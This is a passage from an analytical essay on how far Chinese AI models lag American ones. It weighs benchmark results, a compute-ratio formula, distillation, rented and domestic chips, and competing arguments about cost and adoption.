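| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models, April 2026 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 and American models, April 2026 | 2 |
| AISI | Open and closed models in cybersecurity, 2026 | 4–7 |

All these lags are measured between release dates. If American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release their models, the real lag is longer.

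### Is the lag growing?

In July 2026 Chinese models appeared to be catching up quickly with American ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed.

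K3 did less well on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control using any of them, while the best models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

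By December, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best one, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was four points in January. Artificial Analysis revised the index in between and now gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions, so part of the increase may come from the new test. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

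A wider gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. If the best American models gain seven points every one to two months, 18 points are only about three to five months of progress. That pace may not last, so the calculation probably understates the lag.

Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave around 3 percent. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 3 percentage points on the mathematics test but by 34 on PortBench.

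In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". This is the highest recent figure, though it is not a measurement, and it would be only a month more than the lag CAISI measured in the spring.

The lag probably shrank between late 2025 and mid-2026. It may have grown since then, but the evidence is a few weeks of data from one index. The November export rule is too recent to explain the change, because labs trained these models on compute they already had.

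### Shared methods

The simple formula leaves out improvements in training methods. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result m-fold a year, and that both labs learn them at once. The second lab then benefits from every method the leader discovers, and the formula becomes:

Lag in years = ln(R) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(m))

If m is 3, the predicted lag for a tenfold compute gap falls from 18 months to 11. For this, the second lab needs access to the same ideas, but not better researchers. If it learns each method six months late, the lag is 13 months.

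The AI Futures Project argues that such ideas are hard to keep secret. Researchers can learn about a rival's model by reading papers and technical documents, talking to the model or hiring the people who built it. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) gives an example from China, where Zhipu adopted a DeepSeek technique that reduces the compute and memory a model needs for long texts. But Chan says American companies have become less willing to publish their best research, which could lengthen the delay.

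Other advantages can reduce the predicted lag to match the measured lags. The table adds these advantages one at a time, starting from R = 10 and g = 4.5.

| Assumption added | Predicted lag in months |
|---|---|
| None: compute alone | 18 |
| Methods improve threefold a year and both labs learn them at once | 11 |
| The second lab puts twice as large a share of its compute into its main model | 7 |
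| The second lab also needs half as much compute for the same result | 4 |

The last two results match Epoch AI's averages, but many other combinations would too, so the match doesn't show which advantages Chinese labs have.

### More efficient models

Chinese labs have achieved high scores with little training compute. In the table, one unit of compute is a trillion trillion operations.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Epoch AI score |
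|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored five points lower, a difference that takes about four months to close at the usual rate of progress. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute, which would mean a 22-month lag if compute alone mattered.

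Between the two Qwen models, Alibaba raised the score by six points in three months, though Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both. Better methods could explain the gain, but so could training on the outputs of another company's model.

These figures don't prove that Chinese researchers are more efficient than American ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a better comparison than GPT-5 because it used about as much compute as the Chinese models. It scored below the July version of Qwen3 but slightly above DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out the same month as gpt-oss-120b. The AI Futures Project argued that American models from around the time of DeepSeek's earlier R1 model probably offered better performance for their price.

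The final training run is also only part of what a lab spends. Early reports put the cost of training DeepSeek's model at $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put it closer to $1.6 billion because DeepSeek had bought many chips. A lab needs many of those chips for experiments to find out which methods work.

Several of the techniques Chan describes mainly reduce the computing power or memory needed to run finished models. For example, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each word or part of a word. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but can make a model less accurate. American labs use such techniques too, but Chan argues that scarcity has made these methods more central to Chinese research.

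### Distillation

Distillation saves compute because a developer who trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to find good ones by trial and error. It helps developers who are behind most, since the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from.

There is good evidence that Chinese labs have done this, though most of it comes from their competitors. Chan reports that Anthropic attributed large-scale campaigns to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented similar ones. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models.

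The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak cybersecurity results support such an accusation against Moonshot. One possible reason is that safeguards in the public versions of American models block many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about cybersecurity. But Moonshot may also have spent less on training for long and difficult tasks, which would produce the same results.

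Chan thinks distillation is serious but does not fully explain China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognize genuine innovations in Chinese labs' papers. The analysts in Osmonbekov's article also say distillation is not the only explanation.

A successful crackdown on distillation would be a better test of its importance. If American labs blocked most distillation and the lag on unpublished tests grew within a few months, distillation was probably important. The result would be hard to interpret now, because the United States has restricted rented chips at the same time.

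### Concentrated and rented compute

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can train a model half as large as the leader's if it puts five times as large a share of its compute into that model. This is plausible because even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this explanation, because Moonshot is a startup but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. This is only indirect evidence, since Chinese labs don't publish how they divide their compute.

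Huxiu relays an estimate that a leading American lab has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Even if the labs share methods that improve threefold a year, the formula would put DeepSeek more than 16 months behind. CAISI measured a lag of eight months. To narrow the gap that far, DeepSeek would have to make up a factor of about six by concentrating its compute, distilling other models and being more efficient.

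Rented chips explain less of the difference. On Pilz and Khan's figures, counting chips by user instead of location lowers the national ratio from 11 to 8.1. At g = 4.5, this shortens the predicted lag by less than two and a half months. The effect could be much larger for a company that rents as much as ByteDance.

### How the shortage affects labs

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July because it was short of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a university's summary of a South China Morning Post article. The timing, shortly after the release of K3, suggests that Moonshot had enough compute to train a leading model but not enough to serve everyone who wanted it. A shortage lasting months would be stronger evidence, because a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm even a well-supplied company.

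Chinese chips have not filled the gap. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," the consultant Paul Triolo said of Chinese model developers in an article carried by Egypt Independent.

Labs that do get Ascend chips also have to make them work together. A large training run divides each calculation among tens of thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Epoch AI explains that these exchanges take more time as the number of chips grows, leaving processors idle. Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, is far less mature than CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use. RAND's article estimated in 2025 that matching 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more power and make the work harder to distribute.

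DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascends is the best-known example of these problems. Training on them is possible, since Zhipu has documented doing it, and Chan expects the Ascend 950PR to make switching easier because its design is more compatible with CUDA. The useful quantity for a forecast is the share of a chip's rated speed that a lab can use in training. If a lab can use half as much of its Ascends' speed as a competitor can of Nvidia chips with the same rated speed, its effective R doubles, which adds five and a half months to the lag at g = 4.5.

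### Heim's argument

In the RAND article, Lennart Heim argues that benchmarks are the wrong way to measure the effects of a compute shortage, because a country with a tenth of the compute can still train a competitive model. But it can run fewer copies of that model, support fewer leading labs and test fewer ideas.

In April 2025, Heim expected Chinese models to match American capabilities that year, but by December none had surpassed o3. This suggests the compute shortage may affect benchmark scores more than he thought, though one missed forecast is weak evidence.

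Experiments could become a larger part of the American advantage as AI models do more research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. At OpenAI, AI agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, up from half a workday. Both the agents and the experiments they propose need compute. The AI Futures Project has modeled an extreme case in which AI multiplies a lab's research talent a thousandfold but progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers run short of compute to test their ideas.

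If this is right, the formula's constant R is too optimistic for Chinese labs. A lab with more compute would find better methods sooner, and if it kept them secret, the lag would grow even with the same compute ratio.

In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire instead interprets the same lag as evidence that the American lead is holding and export controls are working. But we can't tell from an eight-month lag alone how long the lag would have been without controls. Chinese labs also have less money, so some of the lag might remain even if they were allowed to buy any chip they wanted.

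### Competing on cost and adoption

Chan argues that China is competing in different areas, namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US congressional commission USCC, similarly describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) adds that China has dozens of strong developers, any of which could change the economics of AI.

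This is a real challenge to Heim's argument. Other companies can run open models on American chips, so the use of a country's models depends less on that country's own compute. But Alibaba may earn nothing when others run Qwen, and Chan acknowledges that American companies make far more money directly from the use of their models.

It has become less certain that Chinese models are cheaper. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Huxiu reports that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Heim's argument implies that a developer with older and scarcer chips will have higher costs. However, the cost per task also depends on how many words a model generates before it answers, and GLM-5.4 is only one Chinese model.

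### What would separate the two views

Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because both Heim and Chan expect Chinese labs to keep making good models. If Heim is right, the labs will ration their services, raise prices or leave customers to other providers as demand grows, whereas their models will gain users and revenue if Chan is right, even while China's share of the world's compute falls.

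The most useful figure would be how much paid work Chinese models do, split between the labs' own services and those of other companies. Growth in the labs' own services, without higher prices or waiting lists, would count against Heim's argument. If nearly all the growth came from American companies running the labs' open models, compute would still limit what Chinese labs could sell, but not how widely people used their models.

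The license deadline on February 17, 2027, may provide a test. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, the predicted lag would grow by only about two and a half months at g = 4.5, or by one and a half months if shared methods improve threefold a year. Either increase would be hard to detect, because measurements of the lag from the same spring already range from four to eight months, but service limits and higher prices could appear within weeks.
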